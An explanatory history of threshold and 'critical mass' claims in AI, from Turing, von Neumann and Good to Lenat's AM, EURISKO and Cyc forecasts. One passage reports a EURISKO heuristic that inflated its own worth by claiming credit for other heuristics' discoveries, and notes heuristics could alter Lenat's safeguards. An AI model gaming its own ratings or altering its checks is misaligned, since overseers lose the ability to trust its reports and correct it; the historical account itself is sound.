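# The track record of critical mass and threshold claims in the history of AI

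## What a threshold claim says and where the idea came from

A threshold claim about artificial intelligence (AI) holds that when some quantity passes a certain amount, a system's ability or its rate of improvement changes in kind. The quantity might be the number of facts a program holds, the number of parts it has, or the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers have made such claims since about 1950, usually about general intelligence, the ability to do roughly the range of tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones. Many of the claims use the term "critical mass", from nuclear physics, for the amount above which each step of a process causes, on average, more than one further step. Some 2026 arguments about AI systems that improve AI systems have the same form, and how the older claims turned out is evidence about how far to trust them.

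### Chains of ideas

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing compared minds to atomic piles, as nuclear reactors were then called. He was answering the objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do, which he took from Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer in the nineteenth century. On that view, a person injects an idea into the machine, which responds for a while and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Similarly, when a neutron enters a pile smaller than the critical size, it causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance keeps growing until it destroys the pile.

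Most human minds seemed to Turing to be "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces on average "less than one idea in reply". He thought a smallish proportion were supercritical, so that a single idea may lead to a whole theory made up of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. He considered animal minds definitely subcritical, and asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine.

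Suppose each idea produces k further ideas on average. One idea from outside then leads to k ideas, those lead to k², and so on. If k is below 1, the total, including the first idea, is 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1−k). This total is 2 at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9, and 100 at k = 0.99. It grows without limit as k approaches 1, and is infinite when k is 1 or more.

Much of the steepness in this curve lies below the critical point. Raising k from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the output by ten, and an observer who saw only the output might well conclude that the mind had crossed a threshold, although every chain of ideas in it still dies out. Crossing the critical point changes rather little at first. After 100 rounds, a mind with k = 0.99 has produced about 64 ideas from one, and a mind with k = 1.01 has produced about 173. The difference is unmistakable only after 1,000 rounds, when the totals are about 100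 and 2.1 million.

Because k is an average, a chain of ideas can die out by chance even when k is above 1. If the number of replies to each idea follows a Poisson distribution (a common model for counts of independent events) with a mean of 1.1, a chain that starts from one idea still dies out about 82% of the time. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a system is subcritical.

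In a pile, k rises with size. Neutrons escape through the surface, and a larger pile has less surface for its volume, so a larger share of the neutrons split another nucleus before they get out. Turing did not name a property of minds or machines that corresponds to size, and without one nobody can say how far a given machine is from the critical point. He classed the passage among "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not claim that it was a convincing argument.

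The same paper does give an amount, but for a more modest claim. Turing proposed to judge machines by an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He wrote that he would be surprised if good play required more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He expected that within about fifty years machines with about that much storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them after five minutes. He thought the main difficulty was the programming. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at that rate sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. By 2000 an ordinary personal computer held well over 10⁹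 binary digits, but no program of the time played the game to his standard.

### Machines that build machines

Two years before Turing's paper, the mathematician John von Neumann (1948) described a threshold for which he could give a mechanism, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He started from the fact that organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and that over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. This was puzzling because an automaton that builds another must in some way contain a complete description of it, plus equipment to read the description and carry it out, so one would expect each generation to be simpler than the last.

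Von Neumann's solution was a design for an automaton that reproduces itself. The automaton sits in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of elementary part float in large numbers. Its design goes as follows:

1. Unit A accepts an instruction, which is a string of parts that works like a punched tape, and builds whatever the instruction describes.
2. Unit B copies any instruction.
3. Unit C controls the other two. It has A build the machine that the instruction describes, has B copy the instruction, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.
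4. The designer calls the three units together D, writes the instruction that describes D, and inserts it into D.

The finished machine builds a full copy of itself, including the instruction. This is not circular, because D is complete before anyone writes its description. The designer can also write an instruction for D plus some other device F. The machine then reproduces itself and also makes F. An accidental change in the part of the instruction that describes F passes to the next generation without stopping reproduction, so a line of machines can vary.

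Von Neumann concluded that automata below "a certain minimum level" of complication can build only less complicated automata, while those above it can build automata as complicated as themselves or even more so. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he said that above a critical size, the building of automata by automata could become explosive if someone arranged it properly. He guessed that this size was in the millions of parts but said he had no good estimate. He also had no definition of complication beyond a crude count of parts.

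Von Neumann's design shows that some machine can reproduce without loss, but not that every smaller machine must fail to. He wrote only that complication at the lower levels is "probably" degenerative. Having enough parts is not sufficient either, since several million of them in a heap build nothing. To build something more complicated, a machine also needs a longer instruction, and the extra length has to come from a designer or from accidental changes that happen to be useful. His threshold concerns only construction, so a machine could meet every condition of the design and have no intelligence.

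### Machines that improve themselves

The statistician I. J. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, applied the idea of a threshold directly to intelligence. He wrote that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being a superior if it "could do its own programming". This ability comes in degrees, and Good did not specify how much of it a machine would need. Engineers of the 1950s called early compilers "automatic programming" because they translate a program from a readable notation into the machine's own code. Machines with these compilers did some of their own programming without becoming intellectually superior to people.

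Fourteen years later, Good (1965) gave the best-known version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

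The definition implies only that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An explosion also depends on how large the successive improvements are, and the passage has no premise about their size. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent better, the next designs one 2.5 per cent better, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, but the improvement levels off about 21 per cent above the first machine. In present-day models, the missing premise is a condition on returns to software research, r > 1, where r is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

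The same paper makes two other claims that readers seldom separate from the intelligence explosion. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in August 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if one could be built, a machine at double the cost could be ultraintelligent. That is a very steep rise in intelligence for twice the money, and he gave no reason for choosing that factor. He also guessed that only a machine with millions of units working in parallel could compete with the brain at recalling things from memory, though he allowed that reliable components might make so much parallelism unnecessary. He thought the whole development would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century.

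Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more specific about what self-improvement would take. In a September 1966 article, which Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints in part, he wrote that a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. With a model of its own workings, it could then apply its problem-solving power to itself. The programs of the day were "not quite smart enough", because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Von Neumann's degenerative region describes the same limit for construction instead of programming. Once people had devised programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, Minsky wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

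Another part of the article survives as a quotation in *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay by the novelist Arthur C. Clarke published in Playboy in 1968. In it, Minsky says it is hard to tell how close the "threshold" is, but finds it unreasonable to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. Clarke returned to the nuclear image, predicting "a kind of chain reaction" once machines were intelligent, with generations of computers that might last only a few months. Turing had asked in 1950 whether anyone could make a supercritical machine, and Clarke was now telling a popular audience that it would happen.

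Minsky's version is easier to test than Good's remark of 1951, because an investigator can check whether a program contains a model of its own workings and whether it can tell improvements from failures. Minsky still does not say how much is needed to reach the threshold. His phrase "not quite" suggests that the threshold was near, but nothing in the surviving passages supports this.

### Three claims that often travel together

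These early statements mix three claims: that a system needs a certain amount of something, that its ability jumps at that amount, and that growth beyond that amount causes further growth. A jump here means a rise in ability much steeper than the earlier trend. Good made all three claims in 1965. Each claim can be true without the other two.

Turing's storage figure, if read as a minimum, is only a necessary condition. A computer without enough memory for the program cannot play the imitation game, but adding memory makes no difference until programmers write the program. The computer's ability then rises as the program improves, perhaps gradually, and a large memory does not itself cause that growth.

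Computing itself offers a familiar example of a jump without self-feeding growth. Turing explained that a digital computer with adequate storage, speed and programming can imitate any machine that moves by definite steps from one state to another. A desk calculator cannot do this, however fast it runs. A machine gains this ability when its design includes a small set of operations and a way to follow stored instructions. Adding parts after that gives it more speed and storage but no new kind of computation. This universality is a real change in kind, but it does not by itself make a computer start improving itself. The number of parts one design needs to become universal is also not a general requirement, since a different design may need fewer.

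Self-sustaining growth can start without a visible jump, as the mind with k = 1.01 shows. High ability doesn't require such growth. At k = 0.999, each idea from outside leads to a total of 1,000 ideas, so a subcritical machine could do an enormous amount of thinking as long as people kept supplying it with ideas. A system might therefore reach general intelligence without ever sustaining its own improvement. Self-sustaining improvement might also begin in a system that is very good at writing programs but poor at most other things.

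These claims need different evidence. If a large system does something that no smaller one has done, that is some evidence that the size is necessary. It is evidence of a sudden jump in ability only if systems of intermediate size show a break in the trend. It is almost no evidence about whether the system can go on to improve itself.

### How to score a claim

Threshold claims in the history of AI concern three main kinds of quantity. One is the size of a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules written in a formal language from which a program can draw inferences. Turing sketched such a store in 1950. In his example, a machine that holds "everything that teacher says is true" and is then told by the teacher to do its homework can infer that it should start.

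Another is the number of modules, which are parts of a system that each do one limited job, such as finding the edges in a picture or choosing a word. Minsky later called such parts agents. Claims about modules usually rest on how the parts work together, since no single part is intelligent.

The last is the size of a neural network, a set of simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit combines the signals it receives and passes a signal on, and the network learns by changing the strengths of its connections. In Good's 1965 proposal, a connection's strength had a small chance of rising one step when the connection helped to activate or inhibit a unit, and a small chance of falling when the connection had long been idle.

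Whatever the quantity, the same seven questions apply:

1. Which quantity matters?
2. How much of it is enough?
3. By when should someone reach that amount?
4. What change should follow, and how would an observer recognise it?
5. By what mechanism does the amount produce the change?
6. Did anyone reach the amount?
7. What followed?

The sixth question is easy to overlook. If a project runs out of time or money before reaching its amount, the forecast of the date was wrong, but the threshold remains untested. If the project reaches the amount and nothing changes, that counts against the threshold, at least for that design. If the change occurs in a system with much less of the quantity, the amount was not necessary. No result can count against the claim if its author raises the amount after each disappointment, so the amount, which answers the second question, must be stated before the attempt.

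The early statements answer the first five questions as follows.

| Statement | Quantity and amount | Date | Expected change | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, the pile | None named | None | Ideas sustain themselves | Each idea prompts more than one other |
| Turing, storage | At most 10⁹ binary digits, with a suitable program | About 2000 | Good play in the imitation game | Programming or teaching |
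| Von Neumann | Number of parts, perhaps millions | None | Automata build others as complex or more so | Copying and variation of instructions |
| Good, 1951 | Ability to program itself, no amount | None | Machine overtakes people | None given |
| Good, 1965 | Twice the cost of a human-level machine | By 2000 | Ultraintelligence, then an explosion | Machines design better machines |
| Minsky, 1966 | Self-understanding and recognition of improvements, no amount | None | Rapid evolution of programs | Program works on its own improvement |

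Only Good's and Turing's rows have both an amount and a date. Good's amount is a multiple of the cost of a machine that nobody had built by 2000, so his factor of two went untested in the period he gave it. Turing's storage figure is the only entry that anyone could measure by its stated date, and it belongs to the most cautious claim in the table, which involves neither a jump nor self-reinforcing growth.

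## The argument for a knowledge threshold, from AM and EURISKO to 1987

In Turing's supercritical mind, each idea leads to more than one other, but he did not identify what would make a machine supercritical. In the 1980s the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat proposed that it was how much the machine already knew. He based this largely on two of his own programs, AM and EURISKO, which produced new concepts for a time and then ran short of good ones.

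### AM

*AM* (Lenat, 1976), a doctoral thesis at Stanford University, described a program that explored elementary mathematics by proposing concepts and conjectures, though it could not prove anything. The program started with 115 concepts, mostly from the theory of finite sets, and 243 heuristics. Each concept was a frame, a record with named slots for its definition, examples, generalisations, worth and other properties.

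AM also kept an agenda of tasks, each of which was to fill in one slot of one concept. Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, explained the cycle:

1. AM takes the task with the highest rating and gathers the heuristics that might help with it.
2. Each heuristic that applies can fill in a slot, create a new concept, or add a task to the agenda together with a reason for doing it.
3. The reasons for a task set its rating, and also how much time and memory AM spends on it before moving on.

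AM reached numbers because it looked for pairs of equal sets and found very few. One of its heuristics was to generalise any concept with very few examples, so AM weakened the definition of equality in several ways. One of the results meant "has the same length as", which is a first step towards the natural numbers. Another heuristic was to take a function whose results can be ordered and pick out the inputs that give extreme results. When the function lists the divisors of a number, this leads to the numbers with very few divisors, which are the primes. AM then conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes.

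AM defined about 300 new concepts in a couple of hours, and about half of them were already known to mathematicians. Lenat also had AM alternate between the best task on the agenda and a random one. This only halved its speed, but AM no longer looked like a rational researcher to the person watching.

AM's good results did not continue. In 1979, Lenat argued that this was because AM could discover new mathematical concepts but not new heuristics, so when it moved from sets to numbers, it had no new heuristics about numbers to guide it.

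### EURISKO

His remedy was to have a program explore heuristics as one more subject. This proved much harder than he expected, and *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) explains why. AM stored each concept's definition as a short program in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. A small change to a short Lisp definition often gives another meaningful definition. For example, AM could make "set of sets" more general by replacing the word for a set with the word for a list. The heuristics were also written in Lisp, but many had conditions or actions more than a page long, and small changes to these nearly always produced nonsense.

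Over six years, Lenat split the heuristics into many specialised slots, such as one for actions that print a message at the end. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same kinds of change began to produce useful heuristics again. EURISKO could also add its own slots, and it found on average one new kind for every seven heuristics.

EURISKO's best-known success was in a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player designed a fleet of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than 100 pages of rules. A ship had about 50 parameters with about ten possible values each, so nobody could try every design. Lenat entered 146 concepts about the game by hand. EURISKO then designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. One rule was to set a parameter near,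 but not at, its most extreme value.

Most players in the 1981 tournament brought about 20 large, fairly agile ships, each with one huge weapon. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left the opponent with 15 ships and EURISKO with 81. After three more exchanges, the opponent had 1 ship and EURISKO had 46. EURISKO won the tournament, and when the organisers changed the rules for 1982, it won again with a very different fleet.

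These victories were partly Lenat's. After about every 12 hours of running time, he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40 per cent, and thought neither could have won alone. He told the journalist George Johnson that he "never did actually play Traveller by hand", so he brought no experience of the game.

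EURISKO did less well in mathematics. It started with about 200 concepts and in 500 hours considered another thousand, 200 of which proved interesting. It also produced 11 valuable heuristics, but none was the kind of powerful rule specific to sets or numbers that AM had lacked. Lenat suggested that mathematicians might have explored the territory so thoroughly that little remained for simple methods to find, or that the program's mathematical knowledge might have been in too rigid a form.

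A program that rates its own heuristics can also overrate them. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created quickly rose to a worth of 999 out of 1,000 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture. The heuristics could alter any safeguard that Lenat wrote in ordinary code, so he eventually made a small part of the program impossible for them to change.

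### Criticism and reply

Other researchers found it difficult to tell which parts of AM produced its results. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as their example of a wider problem in AI, in which researchers build impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. Lenat's thesis gave the heuristics in English, using phrases such as "not very often" without explaining how the program made that judgement. Lenat admitted some sloppiness. He also explained that groups of heuristics listed separately in the thesis were sometimes one large piece of code, so AM in a sense had about 150 rules.

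Lenat and John Seely Brown published their reply in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). They based their case on how a program represents its concepts rather than on the details of the thesis. They argued that the difficulty of learning new heuristics had shown why AM succeeded in the first place. Much of the fit between small changes in code and meaningful changes in mathematics had come from Lisp. Lenat and Brown also compared their programs to perceptrons, the simple neural networks of the 1950s and 1960s. They suggested that in both, adequate behaviour comes from the interaction of many small and fairly simple parts, though EURISKO's parts were heuristics instead of weighted connections.

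This made AM's success look less general than it had in 1976. By 1987, Haase had written in *Discovery Systems* that the "seeming promise of AM was not borne out". His explanation was that discovery continues only if a program can build further concepts from its new ones. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, accepted that AM's behaviour was novel and interesting but called it a "methodological failure", because nobody had followed it up with studies of why it succeeded and failed.

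### Knowledge as the source of power

Lenat and Feigenbaum made a broader argument in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). Edward Feigenbaum, of Stanford, was a leading builder of expert systems, programs that solve problems in a narrow field using rules obtained from human specialists. By then, Lenat had moved to MCC, a research company in Austin, Texas, to build Cyc, a large knowledge base.

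Lenat and Feigenbaum defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in a seemingly immense space of possibilities. From this they derived the Knowledge Principle, which holds that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of its specific knowledge about that task. General reasoning methods are not enough, because they leave too many possibilities to search. Lenat and Feigenbaum also proposed that intelligence needs no sophisticated reasoning method that researchers had yet to discover.

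For any single task, they described three thresholds in the amount a program knows:

- At the well-formedness threshold, the program has the minimum knowledge needed to state the problem.
- At the competence threshold, it performs like a typical practitioner. Up to this point each added piece of knowledge brings a larger gain than the one before.
- At the total expert threshold, it can also handle almost all the rare cases. Further knowledge about the task then brings very little.

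Performance therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest around competence. This claim is about a jump in performance on one task, not self-reinforcing growth. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that 50 to 1,000 if/then rules were enough for competence in many useful tasks, and that about as many again would take a program much of the way to expert level.

Their main example was DENDRAL, a program begun at Stanford in 1965 that works out the structure of a molecule from chemical measurements. The problem was to find how the atoms in a compound with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N are joined together. The number of structures DENDRAL had to consider fell as its builders gave it more sources of information:

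| Source added | Structures left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | Starting point |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 | 2.9 times |
| Heuristics for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 | 11.5 times |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2 times |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 | 1,074,648 times |

The number of candidates falls by a factor of about 43 million, or a little over seven and a half orders of magnitude. The NMR rules account for six of these orders of magnitude, and the other three additions together account for only about one and a half. Someone who saw only the last column could easily take this for a threshold, since a program with four of the five sources still has over a million candidates.

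However, the table doesn't show what happens as the amount of knowledge grows. The last source, NMR, differs in kind from the others, and without it, much more chemistry of the fourth kind might have removed few candidates. The final step also combines knowledge of how to read an NMR measurement with new data from the sample itself. The reduction credited to each source depends on the order in which the sources are applied, because two sources may rule out many of the same structures. Lenat and Feigenbaum also chose a problem in which the search ended with one candidate, which they wrote happened in many problems but not all.

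DENDRAL is good evidence for the Knowledge Principle itself. With the right rules, a 1960s computer could do what a blind search would need millions of processors to match. Later expert systems also supported the principle, because their reasoning was too simple to explain their performance on its own. MYCIN, which gave medical advice, worked backwards exhaustively from each possible conclusion. R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation had used since 1981, worked forwards exhaustively from the facts.

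### The breadth hypothesis and the campfire

Expert systems failed abruptly outside their field. Given a description of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, a program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles. Lenat and Feigenbaum contrasted this with an engineer facing an unfamiliar faulty circuit. The engineer can fall back on general electronics, then on experience of mechanical devices, and may finally shake the circuit. The engineer might also remember the last time their car broke down.

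This comparison led to the Breadth Hypothesis, which holds that intelligent behaviour in unexpected situations often requires a system to use increasingly general knowledge or draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. The system therefore needs what the authors called consensus reality, the things people assume everyone knows. For example, a reader who sees "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York" knows from the size of statues, not from grammar, that the statue was not flying.

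Lenat and Feigenbaum used AM and EURISKO as evidence about learning. They wrote that both programs probably had enough methods but too small an initial knowledge base. They compared the programs to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees to start a major blaze. They argued that new knowledge attaches to old knowledge, and adapted a phrase from Minsky to say that the more you know, the more and the faster you can learn.

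They drew three curves for the rate at which a system gains knowledge, against the amount it already has:

- People enter knowledge by hand at a fairly constant rate. As the knowledge base grows, related entries take longer to find, but there are more similar entries to copy and edit.
- Learning through language, by reading or talking, is slow at first and then overtakes hand entry.
- Learning by discovery starts out even slower but keeps accelerating.

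Hand entry and reading can supply only what people already know, so going further requires discovery. The resulting programme had three stages. People would first build a large knowledge base by hand, the system would then learn mainly by reading, and finally it would do its own research.

The crossover is the point where the reading curve passes the hand-entry curve. It differs from a critical mass because it depends partly on how fast people enter knowledge by hand. Suppose people enter 100,000 frames a year, and reading adds 20 per cent a year to what the system already knows. Reading overtakes hand entry when the system has 500,000 frames. If the project doubles its staff and enters 200,000 frames a year, the crossover moves to a million frames, although the system reads no better than before.

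In this example, learning continues even below the crossover. A system with only 1,000 frames would reach 500,000 by reading alone in about 34 years. A real critical mass would require the process to fail at low levels of knowledge, for instance because too few of the system's new concepts lead to further good ones. The three curves alone don't show such a failure, since a very low rate at the left of the graph still produces growth.

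### Did the programs lack knowledge?

By 1987 Lenat had given three explanations of much the same events. In 1979 he said that AM lacked new heuristics. In 1983 he said that its definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, so changes to them seldom produced anything meaningful. In 1987 he said that both AM and EURISKO lacked common sense. These explanations are compatible, since a program with more knowledge might find better heuristics and representations. But they imply different remedies, and only the last is a reason to build a very large knowledge base.

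The closest evidence to an experiment favours the explanation from 1983. When Lenat divided the heuristics into smaller pieces, EURISKO started to produce valid new ones, although he had not given it a large store of everyday facts. Representation was therefore at least one of the obstacles, though others may have remained. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that the need for consensus reality had surprised them after several thousand hours of computing in half a dozen fields. They had expected the limit to be computing time, and had hoped it would be the need to learn new representations.

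EURISKO's victories in the game Traveller are evidence against this argument. In 1983 Lenat gave EURISKO's "absence of common sense knowledge" as a reason why it had few preconceptions about good fleets. Many of its winning ideas were loopholes. For example, one hit on a ship's crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough. A program with more knowledge of real navies might have missed this. However, common sense may matter least in a game with artificial rules, which would also limit what the victories show about intelligence in general.

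A rough calculation using the k of Turing's pile gives no sign of a threshold either. It treats each starting concept as an idea from outside and assumes that both programs had nearly finished finding good concepts. The total is then 1/(1−k) times the starting number. AM went from 115 concepts to about 265, counting only the new ones that mathematicians recognised, so its k is about 0.57. EURISKO's mathematics went from about 200 concepts to about 400, so its k is about 0.5. EURISKO began with nearly twice as many concepts as AM and did no better by this measure, though the two counts used different standards for which concepts were worth having.

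Lenat and Feigenbaum answered this kind of evidence by placing every program ever written, including AM and EURISKO, so far to the left on their graph that the learning curve was almost flat. Doubling a tiny amount of knowledge would make no visible difference there. But this also means they had no observations from the part of the graph where the curve was supposed to rise. The results from the two programs are consistent with a curve that bends upwards at a million frames, at a billion, or never.

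Nobody ran the same program with several different amounts of general knowledge while keeping its heuristics and representation fixed, which would have been necessary to separate the explanations. The experiment would have been difficult for anyone except Lenat, because he had not published the code. He had also built the programs, removed their bad heuristics, judged many of their discoveries and explained their failures. He therefore knew their behaviour well, and he recorded some awkward facts about it, including his own share of the Traveller victories. But outsiders could not check whether a program had run out of knowledge or Lenat had run out of ideas about what to try next.

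AM established that heuristic search can get from a small part of set theory to prime numbers. One working program is enough to show that something is possible. A claim about what all programs need is harder to support, and although AM and EURISKO both stalled, they had the same author and largely the same design, so they are closer to one case than to two.

### From narrow tasks to general ones

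The expert systems were a much larger body of evidence, with different builders and fields. According to Lenat and Feigenbaum, there were thousands of them by 1987, and over a thousand were profitable. They explained this success well by pointing out that many useful tasks are narrow. A few hundred rules covered most of such a task, and a specialist could correct the program's mistakes one at a time until few remained.

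That explanation makes it hard to extend the result to general intelligence. A million frames is 1,000 to 20,000 times the number of rules Lenat and Feigenbaum gave for competence in a narrow task, even if a frame is treated as roughly equal to a rule. No single specialist can say when a general system has become competent, and testing it on a fixed list of cases does not reveal what it still lacks. Expert system builders had also made each field manageable by simplifying it. Lenat and Feigenbaum recognised that these simplifications prevented separate systems from working together, and thought that joining many of them would itself require something close to full knowledge of consensus reality.

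John McCarthy, who had invented Lisp and favoured logic as the basis for AI, questioned whether more knowledge could simply be added. He read a draft in May 1987 and sent Lenat and Feigenbaum his comments in June. He pointed out that MYCIN contained no knowledge of events that happen in time or of the fact that bacteria are organisms. He asked whether someone could add this knowledge as rules or would have to rewrite the program from scratch with a new set of basic categories. McCarthy guessed that MYCIN needed a new foundation but could keep its existing rules more or less intact.

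If he was right, a program can have the required number of rules and still be unable to use the next one. The published paper partly answers this objection. When the Cyc team found something awkward to represent, they added new kinds of slots, and they were putting much of their effort into representing time, space and belief. So the categories could change as the knowledge base grew. Only trying it could show whether the changes would remain manageable with a million frames, as Lenat and Feigenbaum said about most of their open problems.

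McCarthy's other example was a horse at a birthday party. Suppose a system knows about horses and about children's parties, but nothing that connects them. If someone proposes to give the children rides, the system has to work out whether the horse suits their ages, what to do with those who are frightened, and whether the others should watch or play in the meantime. McCarthy believed that bringing the two bodies of knowledge together requires logic or something equivalent, which bears directly on the proposal that intelligence needs no new reasoning methods. Lenat and Feigenbaum mentioned that a million frames allow about a trillion pairings, as a sign of how much could follow from so few entries. But nearly all of these pairings are useless, and the system must find the few that matter. The two researchers put this problem off until the knowledge base was large enough to study it.

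An expanded version, *On the thresholds of knowledge* (1991), drew a long reply from the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith. He objected that the argument went straight from broad intuitions about knowledge to a detailed project plan, with very little theory in between. Without such a theory, it is unclear what a frame has to contain before a system can be said to know something, so two teams measuring a threshold in frames could count the same knowledge very differently.

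### A million frames

Despite these gaps, the 1987 paper gave specific figures. It predicted that a knowledge base of under a million frames would significantly improve performance through generalisation and analogy, and estimated that building it would take about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and a decade. These figures allow $250,000 for each person-year and, with a working year of 2,000 hours, about 24 minutes of work for each frame.

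The figure of a million came from three estimates. For Cyc, Lenat's team multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames per article to get 900,000. A Japanese project to build an electronic dictionary allowed one frame for each of 200,000 words in each of a few languages. Minsky assumed that a person stores four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood, or about 800,000 in 200,000 hours. These are estimates of how much a person knows or a reference work covers, not of the point at which a system begins to learn quickly. Their agreement is therefore better evidence for the size of the task than for the position of a threshold.

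Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that 20 to 50 per cent of this knowledge might be enough. They reasoned that a system which knows 30 per cent of the concepts people use in analogies would recognise about 30 per cent of the analogies, assuming that good ones are evenly spread. On that assumption, the benefit rises in proportion to the share known, without a jump at any point. But they said that the real distribution might be uneven, and that they would have to build the knowledge base to find out.

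They called the evidence "overwhelming" for the Knowledge Principle, strong for the Breadth Hypothesis, moderate for the three-stage programme, and only suggestive that anyone could carry out the programme before 2000. Their dates were not entirely consistent, because they also thought that hand entry and learning by reading might each take about a decade. Counting from Cyc's start in 1984, the two stages together would produce a system with human breadth and depth of knowledge in about 2004.

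Even so, their claim covers more of the scoring questions than any of the early statements. They name a quantity and an amount, give approximate dates, and propose a mechanism by which knowledge speeds up learning. An observer can also measure the expected change by comparing how fast the system gains knowledge from reading with how fast people enter it by hand. Cyc later grew far beyond a million entries but missed its dates, so the amount was tested, unlike Turing's and Good's thresholds.

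## Forty years of dated predictions at the Cyc project

Cyc was the knowledge base that Lenat and Feigenbaum had in mind in 1987. Lenat started it at MCC in 1984, moved it to its own company, Cycorp, about ten years later, and led it until he died in 2023. Over those four decades he repeatedly predicted how much knowledge would be enough and when Cyc would have it. Cyc twice reached an amount he had named, but the learning he expected did not follow.

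Lenat originally estimated that Cyc would take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, and that it had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working, according to a 2001 article by the journalist Clive Thompson that is partly reproduced in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*. The later forecasts include dates but no estimate of the chance of success.

### What the staff entered

Cycorp's staff wrote assertions, which are statements in a formal language that a program can reason with. One example in *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) is that people have to be awake to eat. Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat called this knowledge the "white space" in documents, because writers assume readers already have it and leave it out.

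Two sentences that the team took from McCarthy show what they wanted Cyc to do: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Suppose Cyc holds two general rules:

1. People react to an event only if they know about it.
2. People can learn of an event only if they are alive at the time or afterwards.

Given two sentences about Napoleon's death and Wellington's reaction to it, Cyc can conclude that Wellington outlived Napoleon, a fact missing from both sentences. Wellington could react only if he knew about the death, so he must have been alive after it. Explaining why the news would have reached him was harder. The team had to add that people publicise what famous people do, that enemies take an interest in each other, and that people who bring important news to a powerful man can hope for a reward. The team eventually wrote out a tree of human goals.

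Most assertions in Cyc hold only by default and within a context. "Vampires don't exist" belongs to one context and "Dracula is a vampire" to another, so they do not contradict each other. When there are arguments for and against a conclusion, Cyc collects and compares them.

The team began with frames but found many statements that did not fit them. For example, "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three things, and a slot in a frame relates only two. The team therefore moved to a richer logical language. After that, people usually measured Cyc in assertions instead of frames, which makes its early and late forecasts hard to compare.

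### The forecasts

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd set out the first plan in *CYC* (1985). The team would encode about 400 articles, each of a different type, from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, and the unstated common sense needed to understand each one. Cyc would then hold about 10,000 frames. Between 1988 and 1993, a larger staff of 10 to 50 people would add the remaining 30,000 or so articles, mostly by copying the entry for a similar article and editing it. At one paragraph per person per day, this would take about 150 person-years.

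The plan assumed that new articles would require fewer new common-sense frames over time. In autumn 1985 a typical new article required dozens, but the team guessed that after the first few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new frame for every ten articles. They said that if the 400 articles were not within reach after a few years, it would be time to rethink the entire project. If expert systems connected to Cyc did not improve, however, the team could still argue that Cyc might not yet have passed the "knee of the curve" and that they might have to wait until it was nearly full size.

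The 1985 paper also describes a "critical mass" of users. Lenat and colleagues expected that a large enough knowledge base would attract other researchers and engineers, whose work would enlarge it and so attract still more. Growth through outside users and Cyc's learning by itself could each happen without the other.

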